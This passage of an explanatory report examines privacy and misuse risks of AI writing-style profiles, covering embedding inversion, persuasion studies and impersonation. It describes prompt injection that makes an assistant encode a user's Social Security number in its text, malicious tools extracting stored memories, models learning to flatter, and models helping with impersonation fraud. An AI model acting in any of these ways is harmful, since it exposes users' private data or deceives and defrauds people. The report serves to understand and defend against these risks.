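That is a real signal but a weak one. If one user in ten had a certain memory, about 18 percent of the program's positive answers would be right at its normal setting:

(0.1 × 0.638) / (0.1 × 0.638 + 0.9 × 0.319) ≈ 0.18

The attacker also has to know which model the assistant uses and pay to train the program, but could then use it against many users of that model.

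An attacker who can slip instructions into the assistant's input can make it encode private data in its text, so the attacker does not have to rely on faint patterns. Fairoze and colleagues did this with a personal assistant that held a nine-digit US Social Security number. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini, although neither model revealed it when they simply asked.

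### Turning stored numbers back into text

A provider may keep embeddings assuming that nobody can read them. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested that assumption with an attack called vec2text. One model makes a first guess at the text behind an embedding. The attacker converts the guess into an embedding, and a second model compares the two embeddings and revises the guess. The researchers allowed up to five revisions.

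The attacker needs the stolen embeddings, must know which embedding model produced them, and must be able to run that model on other text. Anyone can pay to use OpenAI's. Training the attack on it took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. These are the shares of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters:

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
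|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base (open model) | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Every text was between 60 and 80 characters long, so these results apply to a single sentence rather than a whole email. Nora's "The March figures haven't arrived, and whilst I know you're busy" has 64 characters. The health-related texts may have been easier because many followed a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...".

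When the attack missed the exact wording, it usually came close to the meaning. That may be enough for a thief who wants to know what Nora wrote about, but one who wants her style loses the best clue if "whilst" comes out as "while". The test also didn't score capitalization, one of the habits that OpenAI's writing-style feature detects.

Adding random noise to embeddings can make them harder to reverse, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first learns to remove the noise. Another defense adds noise and also produces one embedding for every four tokens instead of one for the whole text. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the attacks it tested could not recover meaningful wording from these embeddings.

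A provider could also keep its embedding model private. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that every reconstruction attack it reviewed needs either access to the embedding model or leaked texts with their embeddings. But the requirements are shrinking. Zero2Text, a recent method, needs no leaked texts or special training, only the ability to send text to the embedding model.

Reversing an embedding that averages all of a person's emails would probably produce a vague mixture, because no single text corresponds to it. But a thief could still use stolen averages to guess who wrote an anonymous post, by converting the post into an embedding with the same model and finding the user whose average is closest.

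An adapter trained on one person's writing raises two further possibilities. In an extraction attack, the attacker has the adapted model generate text and looks for passages that it repeats from its training data. In a membership attack, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the adapter learned from it. A simple test compares how likely the text is with and without the adapter:

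score = log P(text, with adapter) − log P(text, without adapter)

A high score suggests that the text was in the training data, but it could also mean that the same person wrote the text in a similar style. This makes the test less reliable for detecting training data but possibly useful for identifying an author. Chen and colleagues cite research dating back to 2017 on both kinds of attack against ordinary models. How well these attacks would work on a personal adapter probably depends on its size and how often training repeated each text. Even if they fail, anyone with the adapter and the shared model can generate new text in the person's voice and measure that text.

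### Which attacks would expose a style profile

Recipients can see Nora's style without any attack, because an assistant that imitates her well puts her habits into every draft she sends. A closer imitation reveals more of them. Chakravorty's adapter would have revealed very little, because its rewrites were hardly any closer to the author's style.

Tom already has years of Nora's own emails, so he learns almost nothing new from the drafts. A stranger would learn more. ChatGPT Work can start a task when a message arrives, so a stranger could write to Nora fifteen times on different subjects. If she approved the replies, the stranger would have fifteen samples that she might never have bothered to write herself.

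Comparing messages could reveal more than a single message does. If the profile notes that Nora is "more careful when writing to Tom", the assistant may make her emails to him more formal than her emails to anyone else. Tom might notice this if he and a colleague compared the emails they got from her.

An inferred trait such as "lacks confidence" is harder for outsiders to detect. It might lead the assistant to add apologies, and a recipient might infer the trait from them, much as the travel coordinator inferred diabetes. But extra apologies could just as well be Nora's own habit, so they reveal less than the specific requests that a medical condition leads to. To read the note itself, an attacker would have to extract it from the assistant's memory, through Nora's account or a malicious tool.

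A short written profile may be easier to extract than other memories. SPORE had to search because the assistant looked up only a few records at a time. If an assistant adds the whole profile to the prompt for every draft, one successful request could return all of it. Limiting each tool to the memories it needs would not protect the profile from a malicious writing tool, because a writing tool needs the profile.

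If the assistant looks up some of Nora's original emails for each draft, a malicious tool might collect them a few at a time. If the provider stores only embeddings of the emails, a thief would have to reconstruct each one from its embedding, which works much less well for anything longer than a sentence.

Nora typed "You've ignored me twice now" and then deleted it, so the sentence would not appear in any draft and probably not in any summary. An attacker could get it from the assistant only if the edit log itself were included in the assistant's prompt. Even if the provider uses the log only to update the profile, the log could still be exposed through a break-in, a sale of the company or a court order.

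## Using a profile for targeted persuasion

A company that holds someone's style profile could try to persuade them by guessing their character from the way they write and choosing a message to suit it, or by writing to them in a style similar to their own. No known experiment has used a stored style profile to change someone's decision. Experiments on related questions suggest that tailoring usually adds little to a good general message, and that copying a user's style can put them off. Chatbots can still be very persuasive, but mainly through the facts and arguments they supply, which don't require a profile.

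### From a writing habit to a sale

Suppose a firm sells a course in assertiveness and wants to reach people who lack confidence at work. To profit from Nora's profile, it must first judge her confidence correctly from her writing. It then needs an ad that appeals to people like her and persuades her more than its best ordinary ad would. Errors at each step compound. Suppose the firm's software judges 65 percent of people correctly, which is about the accuracy Argamon and colleagues reported in 2009 for detecting anxiety from writing style. If the ad suits 80 percent of those people, only 52 percent of everyone judged will see an ad that suits them for the intended reason.

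Nora's deleted apology reveals little about her confidence, and even large amounts of text predict personality only modestly. REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harm, tested a program that predicted the personalities of 123 Reddit users from their comments. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the users' questionnaire answers, so they accounted for about 6 percent of the variation between people. The comments showed what users wrote about as well as how they wrote, so predictions from style alone might be less accurate.

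The estimate can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In Lee's test, adding one sentence stating that writers adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points.

### Ads matched to personality

Most experiments on tailored messages measure people's personality with a questionnaire instead of guessing it. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, did this with 1,788 participants. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write messages to suit particular personality traits, moral values or political views. In one test, people compared an iPhone ad written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and the more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the extravert ad. Ads written for agreeable people had no such effect.

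A result like that shows that a matched ad beats a mismatched one, but an advertiser wants to know whether a matched ad beats a generic one. The last of the studies tested this with 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both aimed at that person's most pronounced trait. On a scale up to $2,000, people who first saw the personalized Rome ad said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. Comparing each person's answers to both ads gave a difference of $58. For the sneakers, neither comparison showed a reliable difference.

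Nobody in the study bought anything. The generic ads came from a basic prompt, "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", so a professional's best general ad would be harder to beat. Across all the studies, 20 of the 33 effects Matz and colleagues tested were statistically significant. The effects on people's opinions of an ad were stronger than those on what they said they would spend. Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities did not noticeably weaken the effect.

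The researchers wanted to use each person's whole personality, but ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait. A profile with twenty observations about a writer might have caused the same problem, though newer models are probably better at combining them.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, looked at political ads. Microtargeting means tailoring a message to an individual or a small group. The study used one trait, openness to experience, which separates people who seek out new things from people who prefer the familiar. Participants in the UK rated how persuasive they found ten real Facebook ads, and the researchers calculated how badly each ad fitted each person:

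mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

Here z is a z-score, as in Delta. Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the persuasiveness score by 0.07 in a group of 440 people and by 0.08 in a group of about 800. The researchers then had language models rewrite the ads for people high or low in openness. The effect fell to 0.03 for ads by ChatGPT and, for ads by GPT-3, to 0.01, which was too small to rule out chance. A program that scored the ads gave GPT-3's two versions nearly the same openness scores, so GPT-3 seems to have failed to write ads that suited each group.

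Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up. In their simulation, improving the match from typical to perfect would persuade another 2,490 people per 100,000. They counted anyone who rated the ad above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, which is a much smaller effect than changing a vote.

The simulation also assumes that the advertiser knows everyone's openness exactly. Suppose instead that the advertiser has predictions as good as REPHRAIN's, with a correlation of 0.24, and that openness follows a bell curve. Choosing an ad for each person would then reduce the average mismatch by only about 3 percent, compared with sending everyone an ad aimed at the average person:

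1 − √(1 − 0.24²) ≈ 0.03

However, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment in which political ads tailored to people's personality traits were more persuasive.

### Debates with a chatbot

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can adapt its argument during a conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated either GPT-4 or another human for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent had survey data on the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

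GPT-4 with this information had 81 percent higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human debater without it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Human debaters gained nothing measurable from the same information.

Salvi and colleagues first reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it, but they had made a calculation error, which they fixed in a September 2026 *Author Correction*. The data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 49 percent, with a plausible range from a 3 percent reduction to a 128 percent increase. The experiment therefore can't show whether personalization helped.

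*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, since published in *Science*) reports a far larger test. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models were given the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some had also been trained on data that included nine facts such as age and party.

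Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no personalization method added more than one point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence added another 2.29. The researchers also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which added 2.32 points for open models but only 0.63 for commercial ones.

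Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.30 points, so using all the information a model had about a person added about as much as one or two extra claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. A matched ad can outperform a mismatched one because the mismatch annoys people, and GPT-4 can beat a human debater because its arguments are better. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalized models with unpersonalized ones, which is the comparison that matters for a style profile.

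*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues. Personalization looked like the most effective strategy in the first three, but everyone in them got personalized answers, so there was no comparison group. In a fourth experiment, some people got answers without personalization, and there was no significant difference in persuasion between the two groups.

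Salvi and colleagues had only 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, too few to detect a small effect, so their result is compatible with a benefit as small as the one in the larger study. They also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts and may have made the choice of argument more important.

The type of personal information could explain the rest. In a study by Hackenburg and Margetts, summarised in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 tailored political messages to as many as nine personal attributes, but the messages were no more effective on average than a well-written general one. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz objected that tailoring to someone's age or gender won't work if the person doesn't much care about those things, and that personality or moral values would work better. In *Reply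 to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their study doesn't show personalization can't work, and they expect other experiments to find an advantage.

A style profile is more likely to contain the psychological detail that Teeny and Matz recommend, but the traits that show in style may not be the ones that help sell things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* also cites an experiment in which tailoring product ads to openness improved people's attitudes and intention to buy, but tailoring to neuroticism did not. In the 2009 study, neuroticism was the trait that style revealed better than content did.

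### Inferred traits and long-term memory

An experiment on Reddit came closest to testing the whole process, from inferring people's traits from their writing to using those traits to persuade them. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes it. One version of the AI first guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other attributes from their earlier posts. The Decoder reports that this version earned a delta 18 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a generic version and about 3 percent for human users.

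All the AI accounts together earned only 137 deltas, so a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The guesses presumably relied on what people had written about as well as their style. The posters did not know they were part of an experiment, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring could make an assistant less persuasive. They asked 407 people in the UK whether an invented city should follow experts' recommendation to approve a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some participants, it explained its points through their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

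The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while an assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. These differences did not detectably change what people decided. In every group, 54 to 60 percent of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

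The tailoring in this experiment was obvious because the assistant announced that it would base its explanations on the person's background. A company that wanted to manipulate someone would be unlikely to disclose the tailoring. The participants' decision also had no consequences for them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships each day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a second group's had a description of the user based on a long survey, and a third group's had no personal information.

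People did not feel closer to the personalized chatbots. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, they were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from these chatbots. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this was one of many unplanned comparisons, so it may be a fluke.

On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had no stored details to use yet, so the cause may have been its instructions to personalize. Over the five days, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster in the memory group than in the group without personalization. Memory might therefore matter less for how persuasive an assistant is today than for how much personal information it has later. However, the study measured how people respond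 to advice, and the chatbots were not selling anything.

### A million recipients

Even a small effect can matter when a message goes to enough people. Suppose a charity emails a million people. A good general appeal persuades 5 percent of them to donate, and an appeal that suits the reader's personality persuades 6 percent. If the charity knew everyone's personality, tailoring its emails would bring in 10,000 extra donors.

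Now suppose it has one version for anxious people and one for calm people, and software that picks the right version 65 percent of the time. The result depends on how the other 350,000 people react to the wrong version:

extra donors = 1,000,000 × [pg − (1 − p)h]

Here p is the share of people who get the right version, g is the gain from the right version, and h is the loss from the wrong one, both compared with the general appeal.

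| Right version | Extra donors if the wrong version does no harm | Extra donors if the wrong version loses one point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 65% | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0 |

At 65 percent accuracy, the charity keeps about a third to two thirds of the benefit. If the wrong version loses two points, perhaps because readers find it patronising, the charity gets 500 fewer donors than if it had sent everyone the general appeal.

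Some of the remaining benefit doesn't depend on profiles. If 60 percent of the people on the list are calm, the charity could send everyone the calm version and gain 6,000 donors if the wrong version does no harm, or 2,000 if it loses a point. The software would add only 500 more donors in the first case and 1,000 in the second. That may still be worthwhile, because a language model can write extra versions for almost nothing.

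These figures describe people who act, whereas the 0.43 points in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are an average shift on an opinion scale. That shift could mean that many people moved very slightly and nobody changed their vote.

### Copying the listener's style

A style profile could also help an assistant sound like the person it is talking to. If Nora writes "whilst" and keeps her sentences short, the assistant could do the same in its replies. It would not have to guess her personality, which is the weakest part of targeted advertising.

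People who are getting on well tend to use small words such as "the", "of" and "I" at similar rates. Researchers call this language style matching, and usually measure it with a formula like this for each type of word:

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two speakers' rates. If pronouns make up 12 percent of Nora's words and 8 percent of the assistant's, the match is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. The overall score is the average across several types of word.

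In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested whether people like a chatbot more when it matches their writing style. They had 162 Americans chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot kept to one friendly, moderately formal style. For the other half, software measured the style of the user's last five messages before every reply and gave the chatbot instructions for adapting to it.

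People were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot than with the steady one, found it less personal, and thought it was worse at adapting to them. Trust and rapport were also slightly lower for the adaptive chatbot, but not significantly. Brandt and Wang suspect that its changes of style made it seem inconsistent.

The experiment is weaker evidence against style matching than it looks, because the two chatbots matched their users' style about equally well on average. The main difference between them may have been how much their style changed from one reply to the next. An assistant with a stored profile could keep its style consistent. Brandt and Wang also cite earlier studies in which matching made chatbots seem more trustworthy, particularly to people with a considerate way of talking.

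Other evidence is mixed too. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on language models that used the sociolect (way of speaking) of their own social group. In the Reddit experiment, a version of the AI that had learned the forum's style seems to have done worst, with a success rate of around 9 percent, but that style was the whole community's and not that of the person it was trying to persuade.

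Some people enjoy having an assistant copy their writing style. *Generative Confidants* (2026) reports on people who kept diaries of their conversations with AI about personal matters. When one of them wrote "lol thank you", the assistant began its answer with "LOL", and it called another "mate". In ten participants' conversations, the assistant picked up words, names or a style they liked. In interviews, people said an assistant's ability to follow their instructions about how to talk helped them trust it.

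More trust in a chatbot doesn't necessarily change what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for charitable donations. The changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. Nobody appears to have tested a chatbot that copies one person's style from a long-term profile and then tries to change that person's decision.

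### Who does the persuading

An advertiser may not need to see a profile, because it can tell a platform what it wants to sell and let the platform choose the audience. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, published in August 2026, reports that Meta says it can use people's interactions with Meta AI to personalize ads across its services. Meta says it does not use conversations about sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion, for this purpose.

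According to Axios, OpenAI and Google are also exploring advertising on their chatbots. The article does not say whether ChatGPT's memory would help choose the ads, and it does not mention OpenAI or Meta using writing style. But the term "interactions" is broad enough that it could cover style. If it does, Meta's exception would offer limited protection because it depends on the topic of a conversation, and misspellings and repetition could hint at a health problem even in a conversation about football.

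The provider of an assistant is in a stronger position than an advertiser because it holds the profile and controls the conversation. It might want to sell a more expensive plan, favour a partner's product or keep people talking for longer. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) found that language models use persuasive techniques in virtually all everyday conversations, even when nobody asks them to. They mostly appeal to logic or numbers, and use more emotional techniques when the subject is mental health. A provider could therefore steer users by changing which facts the assistant mentions, without using their profiles.

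A profile could help the provider learn more about a user. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Axios that the more information a system has about someone, the more naturally it can ask for other private details. This is consistent with the DeepMind study, in which people gave more details to the chatbot with a memory. Axios reports that few rules directly govern this kind of persuasion, although some laws ban certain forms of manipulation.

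An assistant can also influence people without a company intending it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to flatter. Akbulut and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and others that models' personal advice was more flattering than advice from humans, and that reading it made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which training models to sound warmer also made them less accurate and more likely to flatter.

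A system that tries to reduce editing, as CIPHER does, could develop a similar problem. If Nora always softens criticism of her own work before sending a progress report, the system would learn to leave the criticism out, and the reports might begin to give both Nora and her manager too favourable a picture of how the work is going.

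## Using a profile to impersonate someone

A thief with Nora's style profile could have a language model write emails that sound like hers. Whether they would convince anyone depends on how the thief produces them and who checks them. Models given a few writing samples in a prompt often fail to imitate the writer, but a model trained further on one person's messages has fooled that person's friends in short chats. These experiments used books, reviews and private messages rather than a product's stored profile. None of them shows that copying someone's style makes a fraud more likely to succeed.

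### What a profile adds to public posts

A profile that records how someone writes to each person would help an impersonator match the style each recipient expects. Suppose Nora opens emails to Tom with "Morning" and signs them "N", writes to her manager in full paragraphs, and texts her partner in lower case. She has published almost nothing, so a stranger without the profile might find only her LinkedIn page to imitate. Its style would be wrong for most purposes, and an email to Tom written that way would look odd.

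A thief can also paste a written profile into any chatbot as a prompt. An adapter takes more work to use because it runs only on the shared model it was built for. An intruder in Nora's account can simply ask her assistant to write in her style.

A description can still mislead an impersonator. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends posing as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because she had used them for a different grammatical purpose. A profile that said only "uses semicolons often" could cause a model to make the same mistake.

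### Convincing a stranger

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), language models and trained creative writers imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers saw one passage by a model and one by a human, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style.

The researchers gave some of the models instructions and a few examples in the prompt. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT by continuing its training on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the model's passage. The percentages for prompting are converted from the study's odds ratios.

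| Readers | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 28 trained creative writers | 29% | 74% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs of machine writing. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, and the imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on.

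The human and machine writers had the same detailed instructions about content, so this is fairly good evidence about style. But readers were choosing between two imitations, so the result does not show that anyone would mistake the model's passage for the author's own. Novelists also have unusually distinctive styles, and a model can learn from their whole books. Chakravorty's adapter, trained on scientific papers, hardly moved text towards its author's style.

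### Convincing someone who knows the writer

Friends are harder to fool with an imitation. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez et al., 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then guessed which it was. The researchers used the private message histories of 12 people to build the imitations. Most versions also had a memory system that supplied facts about the person's life.

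| Who was answering | How often people thought it was the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
| Small Llama model, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on the fuller history, no memory | 42% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on the fuller history, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

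The prompted models tended to sound too polished and enthusiastic. Fine-tuning fixed much of that for less than five dollars of computing, although the fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Memory added only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the success therefore came from training on the messages, which captured what the person talked about as well as how they wrote.

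The participants knew they might be talking to a machine and were suspicious enough to reject the real person 29 percent of the time. Tom would probably be less careful with an email that arrived between meetings. Most participants were also computer-science students in their early twenties, who may be better than average at recognising AI. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person.

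Questions about current events, or about where the person was at that moment, reliably exposed the imitations. These models, all from 2024, had no live information, but an assistant with web search and access to Nora's inbox could answer many such questions.

### Getting past a verification program

An authorship-verification program compares features of texts to judge whether the same person wrote them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could pass this check when imitating 400 ordinary writers. The models got five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style. The program then compared the result with the real text. As a baseline, four of the six models also wrote from the summary alone.

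| Type of writing | Accepted as the same author, no samples | Accepted, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Work emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

On emails, models that had never seen the person's writing already passed about 85 percent of the time, probably in part because the two emails made the same points. The samples raised the rate by about 11 percentage points, so the result for emails is less alarming than it looks. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference, and Wang and colleagues concluded that models still struggle with the style of everyday writers, particularly in informal writing.

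The choice of samples mattered more than the number. An attribution program placed the imitated employee among its top five guesses for 69 percent of the imitations based on random emails, but for only 36 percent of those based on emails about a similar subject to the target email. The researchers suspect that a narrow selection shows too little of a person's range. If so, a profile drawn from a whole mailbox could be more useful to an impersonator than one long email thread.

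Zeng and Nini used emails from the same collection, from employees of the energy company Enron, along with text messages and tweets. They reached the opposite result. GPT-4o's imitations failed to get past established verification methods under all four kinds of prompt, probably because the content gave it less help. It had to rewrite a stranger's text in the target's style instead of recreating something the target had written. With one kind of prompt, GPT-4o first listed the habits it noticed in the target's writing and then wrote from that list, which is close to using a written style profile.

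Some of the methods rejected the imitations more accurately than they rejected real texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than people do. However, the emails in the test had no greetings, sign-offs or signatures, which are some of the easiest habits to copy and which a style profile would normally include.

Newer models have not clearly changed the picture. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six of them, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 Amazon reviewers who wrote in a consistent style. They turned each review into an embedding that reflects style, and measured how far apart two embeddings were:

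distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, and the distance is 0 when they point in the same direction. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the real reviewer's text was below about 0.26.

Most of the models had difficulty imitating the writers. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but largely because it copied phrases and whole sentences from the samples. A linguist would consider this poor imitation, but it might be good enough for fraud, since a recipient would not be surprised to see the person being impersonated repeat a stock phrase. The most consistent writers were the easiest to imitate. An unusual style did not reliably make a writer easier or harder to imitate.

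These three studies used fairly simple prompts and did not try fine-tuning. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks, using open models, fooled verification programs up to 78 percent of the time. A thief who does more than prompt a chatbot may therefore get past a program that would have rejected a simpler imitation.

### Does a familiar style make fraud work better?

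Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors them to the recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people in four groups and measured how many clicked the link. The rate was 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails, 54 percent for both emails written by human experts and emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56 percent when a person helped the system.

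With about 25 people per group, the study is too small to show which of the three better methods works best, but all three did much better than ordinary phishing. The AI system's emails could draw on personal facts it had collected about each target. The comparison doesn't show what effect it would have if the emails also sounded like someone the target knew.

More recent experiments have also focused on facts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used a model to write emails from people's public social media data. One group of readers rated examples of these emails as somewhat more realistic (4.17) than a second group rated real phishing emails (3.77). The more personalized an email seemed, the less suspicious readers found it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the amount of workplace detail in phishing messages, but its participants knew the messages were simulated and only said whether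 they would click.

Whether a familiar style makes fraud more likely to succeed therefore remains untested. An experiment could settle the question by sending employees the same request, with the same facts and from the same address, written in a colleague's usual style for half of them and in generic office prose for the rest. Even if a colleague's usual tone does little to persuade anyone, an unfamiliar tone could prompt a phone call that stops the fraud.

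A hijacked account could help an impersonator more than facts about the victim or a copy of their style, because the sender's address is real and the impersonator can quote earlier messages. Zeng and Nini describe several murders in which the killer sent texts from the victim's phone and fooled some recipients for a time. Those cases can't show how much the imitation helped, because the messages also came from the victim's number.

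Models may not refuse to help with this kind of fraud. Every model that Shi and colleagues tested eventually took part in an impersonation involving money. In one example, Claude posed as a son or daughter who had been in a car accident and asked a parent for help with $2,000 in medical bills.

### A named writer's voice for $12 a month

Companies can also sell impersonation. In August 2025, the writing tool Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature for subscribers paying $12 a month. It gave them comments on their drafts under the names of real writers, including Stephen King and the technology reporter Kashmir Hill. The journalist Julia Angwin, whose name was also used, sued Grammarly's owner on March 11, 2026. According to her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the company generated the advice from the experts' published work without asking or telling them.

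Angwin found out about Grammarly's tool from another journalist's article. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes her calling it "a deepfake of my mind". Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that Grammarly withdrew the tool, and Schneider's *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* says it did so on the day of the lawsuit. No ruling has been reported yet.

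The tool wrote comments such as "Sharpen the opening" rather than articles in Angwin's style, so its maker was selling her name and supposed judgment more than her prose. Her legal claims depend on the use of names and identities. A company that offered the same advice without naming her would be harder to sue on those grounds. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) notes that copyright law doesn't protect style as such.

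The New York law that Angwin relies on covers a person's "voice". In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025), a judge in the same court, considered claims by two people who accused a company of selling AI clones of their spoken voices. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that the claims under this law survived, but that copyright did not cover new recordings that only mimicked the originals. The decision concerned sound, and it is far from clear that a court would treat a writing style as a voice.

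Angwin argues in her complaint that publishing her work for people to read did not give Grammarly permission to speak for her. The same argument could apply to someone who isn't famous. Suppose Nora leaves her job and her employer keeps using her profile to write to clients under her name. She agreed to have help with her own drafts, but that did not give the company permission to write as her after she left.

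### When style stops proving authorship

Imitation also harms people who receive real messages, because it gives the sender a way to deny them. Suppose Tom gets a threat from Nora's account and she says that someone else wrote it. The fact that it sounds like her should change the odds that she wrote it as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(sounds like Nora, if she wrote it) / P(sounds like Nora, if an impostor did)

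In the chats studied by Shi and colleagues, people accepted the real person 71 percent of the time and the prompted GPT-4o 5 percent of the time, a ratio of about 13. If Tom thought the odds were even before considering the style, applying this ratio would raise the probability that Nora wrote the threat to 93 percent. People accepted the best fine-tuned model 44 percent of the time, so against that model the ratio is only 1.6 and the probability is 61 percent.

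Style profiles can also make it harder for investigators to tell who wrote a message. When killers texted from their victims' phones, the phone records pointed to the victims, but the wording could show that someone else was typing. Style is most useful as evidence in cases like these, where the message comes from the right account. If that account includes a writing assistant, an intruder can use it to write in the owner's style.

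The verification results suggest that experts can still detect simple imitations, so "anyone could have faked it" is a weaker defence than it sounds. Finding reliable reference samples is a more awkward problem. If Nora's assistant has drafted half her emails for two years, an expert who compares the threat with those emails is partly comparing it with the assistant's imitation of her writing.

Other records may then matter more, such as login times or the provider's copy of the conversation in which the assistant wrote the draft. A detailed edit log could show that a person typed the threat and revised it word by word. Such a log exposes Nora's deleted sentences, but it could also help Tom prove that a threat was real or help Nora prove that it was forged.

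### Checking that a message is real

The simplest protection is for Tom to confirm sensitive requests through another channel. If Nora emails him new bank details for a supplier, he can call her on a number he already has. Replying to the email would only reach whoever sent it. Messaging her on Slack may be no safer, because ChatGPT Work can connect to both Gmail and Slack, and an intruder who controls the assistant might be able to answer in both. Asking "Are you AI?" in the chat won't help either, since the models in the *IMPersona* study stayed in character. Calling about every email is impractical, so the rule has to be limited to sensitive matters such as payments, passwords and confidential files.

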